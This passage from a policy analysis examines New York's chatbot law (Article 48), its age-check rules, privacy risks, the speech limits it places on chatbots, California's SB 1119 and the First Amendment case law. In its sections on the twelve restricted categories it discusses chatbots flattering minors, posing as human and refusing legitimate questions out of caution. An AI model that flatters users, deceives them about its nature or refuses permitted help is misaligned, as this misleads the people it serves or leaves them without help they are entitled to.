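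An accredited outside tester must certify each method every year. The main test is how many minors a method wrongly passes as adults, and the limits are stricter for younger children. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the figures. For every 1,000 minors tested, a method may wrongly pass at most:

- 1 aged seven or under
- 10 aged 8 to 13
- 20 aged 14 or 15
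- 80 aged 16
- 150 aged 17

These limits leave out inconclusive results and users who refuse to provide data. A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to cheat it.

The limits apply to each method separately, so a company that offers several methods can let through more minors overall than the limit for any one method. Suppose a company offers two methods that each pass 15% of 17-year-olds, and lets anyone who fails one try the other. If the two methods' errors are unrelated, about 278 of every 1,000 17-year-olds will get through, nearly twice the limit. Winecoff (2026), in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, argues that future rules should pay more attention to how well a company's whole system performs. Winecoff, who works at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center on technology policy, considers New York's rules a solid foundation with important gaps.

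The rules also give some protection to people who can't or won't show government ID. A company must offer at least one method that doesn't require it, both for the initial age check and for appeals, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. If every non-ID method is inconclusive, a user who declines to show ID can appeal, Winecoff explains. If every method the company offers is inconclusive, and it doesn't otherwise know that the user is a minor, it may presume the user is an adult.

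It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. Section 1801 adopts the "methods" permissible under the SAFE for Kids rules. The accuracy standards are clearly part of what makes a method permissible, but the duties to hear appeals and keep records may not be. James could clarify this in regulations, which section 1803 lets her write for Article 48.

### The fallback and the deletion duty in section 1804

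Most of Section 1804's own requirements for age checks apply only "to the extent" that the relevant regulations are not in effect. Where they apply, a company must use a reasonable method that guards against cheating and keeps little data. It may accept a user's word that he is a minor, but not that he is an adult. It must also offer more than one method, at least one of which must either work without government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the company.

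Reclaim The Net's account doesn't mention that these requirements are a fallback. This matters because the fallback is in one respect more generous to users than the ordinary rules. Winecoff points out that the SAFE for Kids rules generally don't require companies to offer a choice of methods. A company that offered only a face scan could comply with those rules but not with the fallback. However, the word "or" weakens the fallback's promise of anonymity. A company could satisfy the fallback with a face scan and a phone-number check, neither of which need be anonymous.

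According to the printed dates, Article 48, the chatbot law, starts on 1 January 2027 and the SAFE for Kids rules start on 25 January, so companies would rely on the fallback for at least 24 days. If the chatbot law starts in June instead, companies may never need the fallback unless a court suspends the SAFE for Kids rules.

The fallback could also last until both James's own regulations for Article 48 and the SAFE for Kids rules are in effect, because the text applies it where one "or" the other is not. But the phrase "to the extent" suggests that the fallback only fills gaps. A cautious company would offer two methods until James or a court settles the question.

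The duty to delete age-check information applies whether or not any regulations are in effect. A company may not use the information it collects in an age check for any other purpose. It must delete the information immediately after the attempt, unless another New York or federal law requires it to keep some. This is slightly stricter than the SAFE for Kids rules, which let a company delete or de-identify the information, according to the state's press release, *NYS Governor Hochul, AG James Announce Safe for Kids Act Rules*.

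### How many adults would a check refuse?

The SAFE for Kids rules limit how many minors may pass an age check but set no comparable limit on how many adults may fail one. Testers must measure wrongful refusals, and users can appeal them. Winecoff argues that the rules still encourage companies to choose methods that are more likely to turn adults away.

Facial age estimation software can't tell someone's exact age, so a company that wants few 17-year-olds to pass has to set its cutoff above 18. Some adults will then fail the check, and how many depends on how widely the software's estimates vary for people of the same age.

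The table illustrates this with two hypothetical products. Both give estimates that are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error, is 3 years for the rougher product and 1.5 years for the more precise one. Each product uses the lowest cutoff that meets all five limits above, which is an estimated age of about 21.2 for the rougher product and 19.1 for the more precise one.

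| Actual age | Wrongly refused per 1,000 (rougher product) | Wrongly refused per 1,000 (more precise product) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | About 820 | About 640 |
| 21 | About 470 | About 50 |
| 25 | About 80 | Fewer than 1 |

These numbers are calculated, not measured from any product on sale. A real product might also be less accurate for some groups of people, which an average would hide. But some version of the pattern is hard to avoid. Better software nearly solves the problem for 21-year-olds, while most 18-year-olds still fail because they look so much like 17-year-olds.

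A company can avoid refusing some young adults by treating age estimates near the cutoff as inconclusive and sending those users to a second check. If that check is an ID scan, young adults will show ID far more often than older adults, even though the law never requires them to.

Some adults have no ID. Winecoff gives this as one reason for requiring alternatives to ID, but the alternatives may fail some of the same people. An email check depends on traces of mortgages, credit cards and utility bills. An 18-year-old who lives with her parents, or someone who has just moved to the country, may not have left any. The presumption of adulthood would help these people most, if it applies to chatbots.

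If the company offers a restricted version of its chatbot, wrongly failing an age check does less harm than it would under a law that closes a whole website to people who fail. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may not notice the restrictions, but someone managing a chronic illness may badly want a chatbot that remembers her symptoms from one week to the next.

### Could the information leak?

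Companies that check identity documents have lost control of them before. In September 2026 Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology-policy site that opposes age checks, wrote about a breach at an ID-verification company that exposed 153 million scans of driver's licenses. Hackers had been receiving new scans for over a year. Masnick doesn't connect the scans to online age checks, but a chatbot user who uploaded a license would be trusting the same kind of company to protect it. He also cited a 2025 leak of government IDs held by a contractor for the chat platform Discord, which he described as an age-verification breach.

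Masnick concluded that "there is no safe age verification." The breaches are good evidence that collections of ID scans attract thieves, but weaker evidence against methods that don't use an ID. An email check exposes an address that the chatbot company probably already has. The risk of a selfie is somewhere in between, since it doesn't contain a name or license number, but people can't replace their faces after a leak.

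The deletion duty in Article 48 deals with part of the danger. If a company deletes each scan at once, hackers who break in later will find no archive. But hackers with a live feed, as Masnick describes, could have copied each scan before the company deleted it. The duty also works only if companies obey it, and users can't easily check whether they do.

The statute requires the deletion of information collected to determine a user's age without specifying who holds it, so the duty arguably covers an outside contractor as well as the chatbot company. That helps, because the leak in the Discord case occurred at a contractor.

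### Would proof of age sit beside the chats?

A more specific worry is that companies will store people's proof of age beside records of their most private conversations. Article 48 requires companies to delete the proof itself, such as a license scan or selfie, as soon as the attempt to verify age is over.

Companies may have to keep the result of the check for much longer. Inside Privacy reports that the SAFE for Kids rules require them to keep certain records for at least five years, including each user's age status, the date of the check and the method used. If this duty extends to chatbots, an account could carry a note that a face scan confirmed the user as an adult on 3 March 2027. The deletion duty would allow this because it exempts records that another law requires.

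A note of this kind reveals little. The conversations are far more sensitive, and a company can often already link them to a person through an email address or payment card. A paying subscriber therefore loses relatively little anonymity by passing a check. Someone who would otherwise have used a chatbot without giving a name, perhaps to ask about an abusive partner or a drug problem, has the most to lose. They can avoid the check by accepting the restricted version, but a person in that situation may especially want the chatbot to remember what they said.

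ZwillGen reports that age inference could rely on a user's existing activity on the platform, which on a chatbot consists of conversations. Instead of asking for documents, a company could have software search a user's chats for signs of age, such as references to a mortgage or a chemistry teacher. The user would hand over nothing new, but some people would find this more intrusive than submitting a selfie. The deletion duty might not cover the chats, because it applies to information collected for the age check, and the company collected the chats for another reason.

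### Can technology keep identity and chats apart?

One partial solution is for a separate business to check users' ages. The chatbot company then learns only whether the user passed, and the checker never sees the conversations.

Vielkind reports that the SAFE for Kids rules require large platforms to use third-party systems to check ages. ZwillGen's summary describes a narrower requirement, that an accredited third party test and certify the method. Its example of inferring age from platform activity suggests that a company may run some checks itself, so chatbot users can't assume that a separate company will check their age. Using a separate checker also has a drawback, because one that works for many companies handles more documents and is a more attractive target for hackers.

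A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof offers stronger protection. It proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an age check, a trusted body such as a motor vehicle department would put a digitally signed record of the user's birth date on her phone. When the chatbot company asked for proof of age, the phone would use this record to compute a proof that she is at least 18. The company could confirm that the proof came from a genuine record without learning her name or birth date.

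A similar method, the "double-blind" check, hides the user's identity from the website and the website's identity from the checker. The final rules don't require any specific technology, so companies can choose whether to use these methods.

Even a perfect proof wouldn't help a person without documents, because someone must check the user's identity before issuing the signed record. A child could use a parent's unlocked phone to pass the check. The proof also hides the user's identity only during the check. If she then logs in with her work email address, the company still knows who she is.

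### What supporters and critics have said about New York's rules

Most public comment has been about the SAFE for Kids rules, which came out three months before Hochul signed the chatbot law.

Supporters' main argument is that limits for minors are useless if a child can get around them by claiming to be 18. The NYC Health Department (2025) wrote that the state could put the SAFE for Kids Act into effect only with clear and feasible age-assurance requirements. At the July announcement, Hochul said "Age confirmation is everything," according to an automated transcript published as PolitiQuote's *Kathy Hochul*. She said that when social media companies told her they couldn't know whether a user was under 18, she replied that people use AI to figure it out.

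Common Sense Media called the final standards "strong and reasonable." Its chief executive, James Steyer, had also endorsed "privacy-protective age assurance" when Gonzalez introduced the chatbot bill, in a statement published by the New York State Senate. These supporters argue that good rules can limit the harm age checks do to privacy.

James reportedly said in July that this was "not a question of privacy." That seems inconsistent with her own office's rules, which limit companies to the minimum data necessary and forbid them to use it for anything else, according to *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds* (Hughes, 2026). These privacy protections would be unnecessary if age checks posed no privacy risk. James may have meant that the protections are good enough, which is a reasonable but different claim.

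Companies that sell age checks also praised the rules. NetChoice, a trade group that has sued over other states' social media laws, pointed out that these companies profit from the services the rules require. That is a fair reason to discount their praise, but NetChoice has its own interest in opposing the rules. It also overstated its case when it argued that every user must hand something over so that platforms can screen out minors. Adults who are content with a chronological feed or a restricted chatbot don't need a check.

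Civil-liberties groups object more fundamentally. Tsukayama (2024), in *EFF to New York*, argued that protecting children online "shouldn't require sweeping online surveillance and censorship." The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, a human-rights group, similarly says in its *Comments on New York State’s Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) Act* that the law threatens the privacy and free expression of adults and children alike. EFF has continued its campaign since James's office finished the rules. In November, Alajaji (2026) wrote in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* that everyday social media browsing in the two states would "look noticeably different" from January.

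EPIC is also a privacy group, but it has tried to improve the checks instead of rejecting them. In its comments on the draft rules, EPIC (2025) favored giving every user the restricted version by default and checking a user's age only when they ask for a restricted feature. It argued that this would reduce the personal data companies collect and weaken the constitutional case against the law.

EFF and EPIC disagree partly about how free a choice this leaves. If the restricted version is nearly as good as the full one, few adults will need a check, and those who take one will have chosen to. If it is much worse, adults will have little real choice. Social media users who skip the check lose a personalized feed but can still find the same posts by searching or following accounts, while chatbot users would lose parts of the conversation itself, for which there may be no substitute.

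Section 1801 would allow a company to follow EPIC's design by opening every account in restricted form and asking for an age check only when a user switches on a feature such as long-term memory. The section does not require this approach, but James could encourage it through her regulations.

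## Do limits on how a chatbot may talk restrict speech?

Limits on how a chatbot may talk do restrict speech, but the loss to users varies greatly by category. Article 48 limits what a chatbot may say to minors and to adults who have not passed an age check. A rule against encouraging suicide deprives these users of almost nothing valuable, while a rule against opinions changes ordinary conversation.

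### What the twelve categories restrict

Section 1800(8) lists the unsafe AI companion features in paragraphs (a) to (l). In the final text from the New York State Senate, each is a design feature that does something "at any point" during an interaction, so a single reply could show that a feature is unsafe.

Several paragraphs are about what the chatbot claims to be. Paragraph (a) covers outputs suggesting that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. This clearly applies to a chatbot that poses as a teenager's boyfriend. It also seems to apply to one that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class, because the paragraph has no exception for role-play. Even "I'm happy to help" literally suggests an emotion, though a court would probably treat it as politeness.

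Paragraph (b) covers outputs that state or imply that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure. "I'm your friend" and "as your therapist" both qualify, and "as your tutor" probably does too. Paragraph (g) covers deception about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature." The test is whether outputs tend to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, so a company can't defend a misleading statement by showing that most teenagers wouldn't believe it.

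Paragraph (h) covers any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, once the attorney general identifies it by regulation. She has not identified any yet, so the list has eleven working categories.

Paragraph (c) restricts outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asked for them. Because it covers only outputs framed this way, a chatbot may tell a 16-year-old what critics admire in Jane Austen and Charlotte Brontë, but not that it prefers Austen. Paragraph (d) restricts "flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word.

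Under paragraph (e), the chatbot may not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or comment on them beyond a direct response. If a student asks for help with algebra, the chatbot can't ask whether she is lonely. If she writes that she can't cope, a question about what is wrong is arguably a direct response. But suppose she writes that nobody would miss her and asks in the same message how to factor an equation. A careful adult would ask about the first part, but it is unclear whether the chatbot may.

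Paragraph (f), the memory limit, bars the chatbot from using information about the user's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if the user shared it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

The remaining four paragraphs concern harmful and sexual content. Paragraph (i) covers outputs that endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse. "Facilitate" is the broadest of these verbs. It could cover advice on drinking more safely at a party, since that advice could make the drinking easier as well as prevent an injury. Paragraph (j) covers encouragement to keep secrets, self-isolate or avoid help. Paragraph (l) covers child sexual abuse material and sexually explicit conduct, which it defines by reference to a federal statute.

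Paragraph (k) covers outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails, so a company with few guardrails has fewer ways to violate it.

### Which chatbots does the law cover?

New York's older companion law, Article 47, has a much narrower definition than Article 48. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalize new ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Article 48's definition requires none of these three features, so on its face it also covers general-purpose assistants.

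Article 48's exemptions are also narrower than Article 47's. Article 47 exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that its product fits. Article 48 exempts such a system only if the company offers it solely for that purpose and it is "unable to respond" on other topics. The exemption for customer service has the same condition. ChatGPT can't meet that condition because people use it for almost anything.

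Even narrow products could have trouble meeting the condition. A store's customer-service bot may run on a general-purpose model, and if a shopper can get it to write a poem, it is not "unable" to leave its topic. A chatbot that teaches only chemistry might qualify as research or technical assistance. But if a student told it that she wanted to hurt herself, a referral to a crisis line would be a response on another topic. Courts would be unlikely to deny the exemption for that reason, but a cautious company might still leave the referral out.

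The last exemption covers systems that a business uses for internal purposes or employee productivity. An employee can therefore use her firm's assistant without restrictions, but would have to pass an age check to get the same features on her own account at home. The May draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), extended this exemption to state and local government agencies, but the final text mentions only business entities.

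There is no exemption for video games. If a game uses generative AI to let a player chat with a medieval blacksmith, paragraph (a) appears to restrict the blacksmith because he is a fictional human character. California's 2025 chatbot law exempts game bots that stick to the game and can't discuss topics such as self-harm or sex, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley.

### An essay and an allergy

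Suppose a 15-year-old pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks whether it is good. The chatbot replies, "I think this is a wonderful essay. You should be proud of yourself."

"I think" presents the judgment as the chatbot's own opinion, so paragraph (c) applies even though the student asked for it. "You should be proud" is about her emotions and arguably goes beyond her question, so paragraph (e) would apply too.

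Whether the reply is also flattery depends on the essay, since flattery usually means excessive or insincere praise. "Wonderful" may be a fair description of an excellent essay, but it is flattery if the essay is mediocre. A company therefore has to train the chatbot to judge essays well or to avoid praise, because banning a list of phrases can't settle this in advance.

The chatbot could still give the student useful feedback, such as that the thesis is clear, that two examples support it, and that the last paragraph repeats the first. These are judgments, but the chatbot presents them as observations about the essay, not as its personal opinion. Many teachers would prefer this reply. It is less warm, though, which might matter to a discouraged child who would have kept writing after a little praise.

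The flattery rule in the January version of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) would have applied only to flattery at the expense of the user's safety, so it would rarely have covered praise for an essay. The May draft dropped that condition.

The second example concerns memory. A user mentions on Monday morning that he is allergic to peanuts, and on Tuesday evening he asks for a noodle recipe. The chatbot is not allowed to use the allergy, because it is information about his physical health that he gave more than twelve hours ago, so the chatbot could suggest a peanut sauce.

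The limit also applies to anything from a previous session, even if less than twelve hours have passed. If a user mentions an allergy, closes the chat and opens a new one ten minutes later, the chatbot may already have to disregard the allergy. The law does not define a session. The twelve-hour limit also seems to apply within a single conversation, so if one lasts overnight, the chatbot might have to ignore a message that the user can still see on his screen.

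The company could reduce the danger by having the chatbot ask about allergies before it gives any recipe. Paragraph (e) allows this because a question about peanuts is not about emotions. But the user would have to answer every time, and a child may forget to mention something important.

The limit does protect privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, family fights and crushes, and a chatbot that brings these up weeks later can embarrass the user by revealing them to a relative who has borrowed the phone.

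This protection is weaker than Hochul suggested when she signed the bill. According to LaCasse, she said chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. But paragraph (f) restricts the use of the information during an interaction and doesn't require the company to delete it. A company could store the user's messages about his allergy for years and still comply, as long as the chatbot never drew on them, even to suggest a safer recipe.

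### Are the categories too vague?

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the data-privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that New York's categories are "broadly worded and somewhat undefined" and that "it's unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." She still ranked the law with California's as the most comprehensive so far.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned lawmakers in June that vague wording would make companies overcautious. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, predicted "a chilling effect on beneficial AI for youth." Sepe also proposed protecting only children under 13, to preserve teenagers' access to information. This age limit would have excluded Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, who were both older.

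The objection is stronger for categories that are hard to apply. A company can usually tell whether its chatbot claims to be human or produces explicit sexual content, but it is much harder to tell what counts as "matters personal to the user." The phrase surely covers a breakup, but it might also cover the name of the user's dog or that she is studying French. A cautious company would have its chatbot forget all of these.

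The Business Council of New York State made a similar case, with more examples, in its memo of 9 May. The memo is a poor guide to the current law because it addressed an earlier draft. The Assembly version it cites, *A. 10379--A*, still prohibited the chatbot from using personal pronouns to refer to itself. The legislature later accepted some of the Council's objections and left others unanswered.

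| Objection in the May memo | What the final law does |
|---|---|
| A ban on "I" and "me" would break ordinary language | Drops the ban |
| Private lawsuits would create unpredictable costs | Leaves enforcement to the attorney general, as the Council preferred |
| Developers of the underlying AI model would be liable for products they don't control | No longer names developers among the responsible parties |
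| A tutor could not say "I think you did a great job on that answer" | Keeps the restriction on opinions |
| The memory limit is arbitrary and would impair accessibility features | Keeps the limit |
| Educational tools have no exemption | Adds a narrow exemption for research or technical assistance, without mentioning education |
| Companies get no chance to correct an honest mistake before they face penalties | Adds no such chance |

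The tutor example is still a valid objection to the final text, but others were weak from the start. The Council claimed that the rule on emotional questions would prevent a chatbot from asking "How can I help you today?", which is not a question about emotions. Its objection was stronger for "How are you feeling?", which a mental health tool might reasonably ask.

Regulations could answer part of the vagueness objection. The attorney general might, for example, define flattery as praise that a reasonable reader would find insincere. But companies have to prepare before they know what she will write.

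### Is this product design or speech?

Supporters reply that the law regulates a product. Common Sense Media says poor design choices, ineffective guardrails and insufficient testing make harm more likely. When Gonzalez introduced the bill, the group's chief executive called for "feature-based guardrails," according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* also describes the bill as "design-based."

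This argument has considerable merit. A company decides before any conversation begins whether its chatbot will have a human name, remember secrets or ask how the user's day went. It may choose these features because they keep people talking, just as a social media company might choose an endless feed. Most of the categories also don't restrict topics. A chatbot may discuss loneliness, religion or an election with a 14-year-old, as long as it doesn't pose as her friend or tell her which candidate it likes.

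The reply works best for memory, because paragraph (f) regulates what the chatbot does with information rather than what it says. It works less well for the nine paragraphs that begin "generate outputs," because an investigator checking compliance with those has to read what the chatbot wrote and judge what it meant. The law firm Fox Rothschild concluded that the law "prohibits exposure to content, rather than data use," which is true of those nine paragraphs but not of the memory limit.

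The way chatbots work also blurs the distinction. A language model has no flattery feature that an engineer can remove. Training can make flattery rarer, but some will probably still appear. If a company has trained hard against flattery and its chatbot overpraises one poem, it is unclear whether the company has provided an unsafe feature or the chatbot has made an isolated mistake. The phrase "at any point" favors the first, stricter reading.

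### Is "speech code" a fair description?

A speech code is usually a set of rules about what people may say, such as a university's rules on offensive language. Article 48 restricts only the chatbot's replies, so a teenager can still type anything she likes. Whether that makes it a speech code depends on whose freedom is at stake.

The company has some claim that the chatbot's replies are its own expression, because it chooses the chatbot's personality and trains it to answer in a certain way, though no employee writes or approves each reply. The law still lets the company publish its views under its own name and offer the full chatbot to adults who have passed a check. It also doesn't favor one political side, since paragraph (c) treats liberal and conservative opinions alike. Paragraph (i) does distinguish between viewpoints, because it lets a chatbot argue against drug use but not endorse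 it, though few people would object to that distinction for a 13-year-old.

Users also have an interest in what chatbots can tell them. The law leaves minors access to most facts, including facts about depression, sex and drugs, as long as the answer doesn't promote or facilitate harm or become sexually explicit. But they lose advice that the chatbot phrases as an opinion, and any answer that depends on what they said last week. A cautious company might also refuse all of a teenager's questions about drinking, even when a frank answer would make her safer.

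The label "speech code" fits best when applied to the rules for adults who have not passed an age check. The legislature wrote the categories for children, but they also limit what a chatbot may say to an adult until she proves her age. For example, a company may not let its chatbot write a novelist an explicit love scene or give her a blunt opinion on her second chapter until she passes a check, though nobody claims that either would harm her. She can remove the limits by passing the check, which makes them much lighter than a ban. Courts will have to decide whether the state may impose that condition.

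The phrase is partly fair. A government list does determine what a chatbot may say by default, but the phrase overstates the effect on adults who are willing to take a check, and it leaves out the rules on memory and deception, which resemble ordinary consumer protection.

### How California's law differs

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, seven weeks before Hochul signed New York's. It is also known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) includes a copy of the enacted text, which confirms the bill number. LaCasse calls the law Senate Bill 3001, but that number belongs to a Hawaii law mentioned in the same article.

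SB 1119 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Its definition is narrower than New York's, but Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots, because a product can qualify without being designed for companionship. Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027.

California relies heavily on procedure. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a company that lets children use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version, and must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An independent auditor must examine the company's compliance, in most cases by 1 January 2029, and every two years after that. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, and the company posts a summary online.

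SB 1119 also restricts speech, because it lists things a chatbot should not do with children. Its wording is less strict, though. A company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behavior, so one bad reply doesn't necessarily break the law.

| Subject | New York (Article 48) | California (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | No flattery or sycophancy | Reasonable measures against praise that is excessive for the context |
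| Opinions | No output framed as a personal opinion | No general rule |
| Claims to be human | No output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Reasonable measures against claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Memory | No use of personal matters after twelve hours or from an earlier session | Off by default, but a parent can turn it on |
| Information about abuse or bullying | Not mentioned | Expressly allowed if suitable for the child's age |
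| Lawsuits by injured children | No | Yes, for actual harm |

In California, by contrast, the student's chatbot could call a good essay wonderful, because the praise would be in proportion. The chatbot that knew about the peanut allergy could probably use that information, since SB 1119 excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its limits on memory. California also restricts the company itself more, barring it from selling a child's personal information or using what the child says about himself to target advertising at him.

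This makes California's list easier to defend as a response to specific harms. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that even OpenAI supported the law, saying that it pairs strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools." OpenAI's support suggests that large companies can accept the rules, though small companies may find the audits harder to afford. It doesn't show that the rules will protect children.

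California's law is gentler in some ways, but it sets default time limits and New York's does not. A company must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, as Eichen and Leong explain. If it chooses the second, an adult whose age it doesn't know gets the default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day.

California also requires more monitoring of private conversations. If a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The text lets the company choose either option, although Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents. A company that notifies a parent must keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. These duties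 might save a child's life, but they require companies to look for danger in what children write and to keep some of their most painful conversations.

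## How are courts likely to treat the age checks and the speech limits?

Courts will probably uphold Article 48's limits on sexually explicit content and on help with suicide. Its limits on opinions, flattery and emotional questions are much more likely to be struck down, because minors ordinarily have a right to hear such things. The age check is harder to predict. The Supreme Court has allowed age checks for pornography, and several appeals courts have since let states require them for social media accounts or app downloads. But those laws control who may open an account or install an app, while Article 48 controls what a chatbot may say.

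### How much must the state prove?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. When a court hears a First Amendment challenge, it starts by choosing how strictly to review the law, and this choice often decides the case.

| Level of review | When courts use it | What the state must show | Usual winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct, and protected speech isn't at stake | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | The state |
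| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech only incidentally or without regard to content, or it regulates advertising | An important aim, and no burden on substantially more speech than necessary | Often the state |
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts protected speech because of its content | A compelling aim, and the least restrictive means of achieving it | Usually the challenger |

A ban on overnight phone notifications resembles a city's ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m., which regulates noise. A ban on flattery resembles a ban on only those loudspeakers that criticize the mayor, which regulates content because a police officer has to listen to the words to know whether someone has broken the rule. The legislature called flattery a "design feature," but courts look at what a rule does as well as its label.

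### What may a state keep from minors?

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) is New York's best precedent. Texas required a website to verify that its visitors were adults if more than a third of its content was sexual material harmful to minors. An adult-industry trade group sued, arguing that the law burdened adults' access to speech they had a right to see.

The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states have long had the power to keep minors from material that is obscene by the standards for minors, and that this power includes requiring proof of age. He concluded that adults have no right to see such material without proving their age, and that the burden on them is only incidental. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that strict scrutiny should apply, because the law singled out speech by its content and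 adults had a right to that speech.

Critics of Article 48 would rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to strike down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that video games are protected speech and that minors have significant speech rights. A state may protect children from harm, he wrote, but it has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed." He refused to extend to violence the rule that lets states restrict minors' access to sexual material.

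California also lost because its studies found a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not show that the games caused the aggression. This is a bad sign for New York, whose studies of chatbots have the same weakness. In a complaint against Nebraska in May, NetChoice (2026), the technology trade group behind many of these lawsuits, compared social media limits to earlier alarms about books, movies, rock music and video games.

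The two cases are consistent. The state can probably ask adults for proof of age before they get something it may withhold from minors, but it can't justify the age check by pointing to *Paxton* alone if minors have a right to the thing being restricted.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech at all?

If a chatbot's replies are not protected speech, New York has a much easier case, because it only has to show that its rules are reasonable. The best-known ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the lawsuit that Sewell Setzer's mother brought after his death.

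Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. She also allowed product-liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

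The ruling gives New York only limited support. Conway left the question open for later in the case, and the parties settled before she or an appeals court could answer it. A trial judge's decision in Florida doesn't bind courts in New York. Conway was also deciding whether a mother could sue over a particular death, not whether a state may regulate chatbots' replies to everyone.

The state's best argument is that speech rights belong to people, and no person writes or approves a chatbot's reply. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a company is expressing itself when it leaves decisions to AI.

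Challengers can answer that the First Amendment also protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without having to ask the post office for it. The Court did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any rights. On that reasoning, a teenager's right to read an answer might not depend on whether its author is a person.

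The challengers' position looks stronger. People use chatbots to learn about politics, health and history, and if none of this speech were protected, a state could ban chatbots from criticizing the governor. A court is more likely to find some protection than none, and then to decide how much. The predictions below assume some protection.

### What have appeals courts done with age checks since *Paxton*?

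States have won several important appeals, though often on narrower grounds than a general finding that age checks are constitutional.

In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), a Fifth Circuit panel suspended the trial court's orders against Texas's App Store Accountability Act, allowing the state to enforce the law while it appealed. The law requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The panel treated app listings as commercial speech because they propose a transaction in which users often give their data in exchange for the app. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny at most and found that the law would likely pass. One of the three judges agreed only with the decision to suspend the orders, not with the reasoning.

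On 6 July 2026, Justice Samuel Alito declined, in two one-sentence orders, to block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification (Associated Press, *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification*, 2026). The orders gave no reasons, so they are little indication of how the Supreme Court would rule after a full hearing. The Washington Legal Foundation objected in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026) that app stores also distribute fully protected speech.

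The Texas ruling is a poor fit for Article 48. The panel suggested that the Texas law might not regulate speech because it "does not target any substantive content," but New York's list of unsafe features mostly targets such content. A chatbot's opinion about a novel is also not an offer to sell anything, even if its operator charges a subscription.

Ohio's victory may be more useful to New York. Its law forbids children under 16 from opening accounts on certain platforms without a parent's consent. The legal blog internetcases reports that the Sixth Circuit treated the law as content-based and applied strict scrutiny, but still upheld it as narrowly tailored to protecting children. States rarely pass that test. However, in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), one judge wrote the lead opinion, a second wrote separately and agreed only with the result, and the third dissented,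 so other courts have reason to give the lead opinion's reasoning less weight. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported in October that NetChoice was preparing to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. The legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, urged the Supreme Court to overturn it. Masnick, writing in the Techdirt collection *Netchoice stories* (Masnick and Gellis), accused the judges of cherry-picking horror stories about social media and ignoring evidence that the picture is more complicated. He had predicted that after *Paxton* age checks would spread beyond pornography, and the Ohio case suggests he was right.

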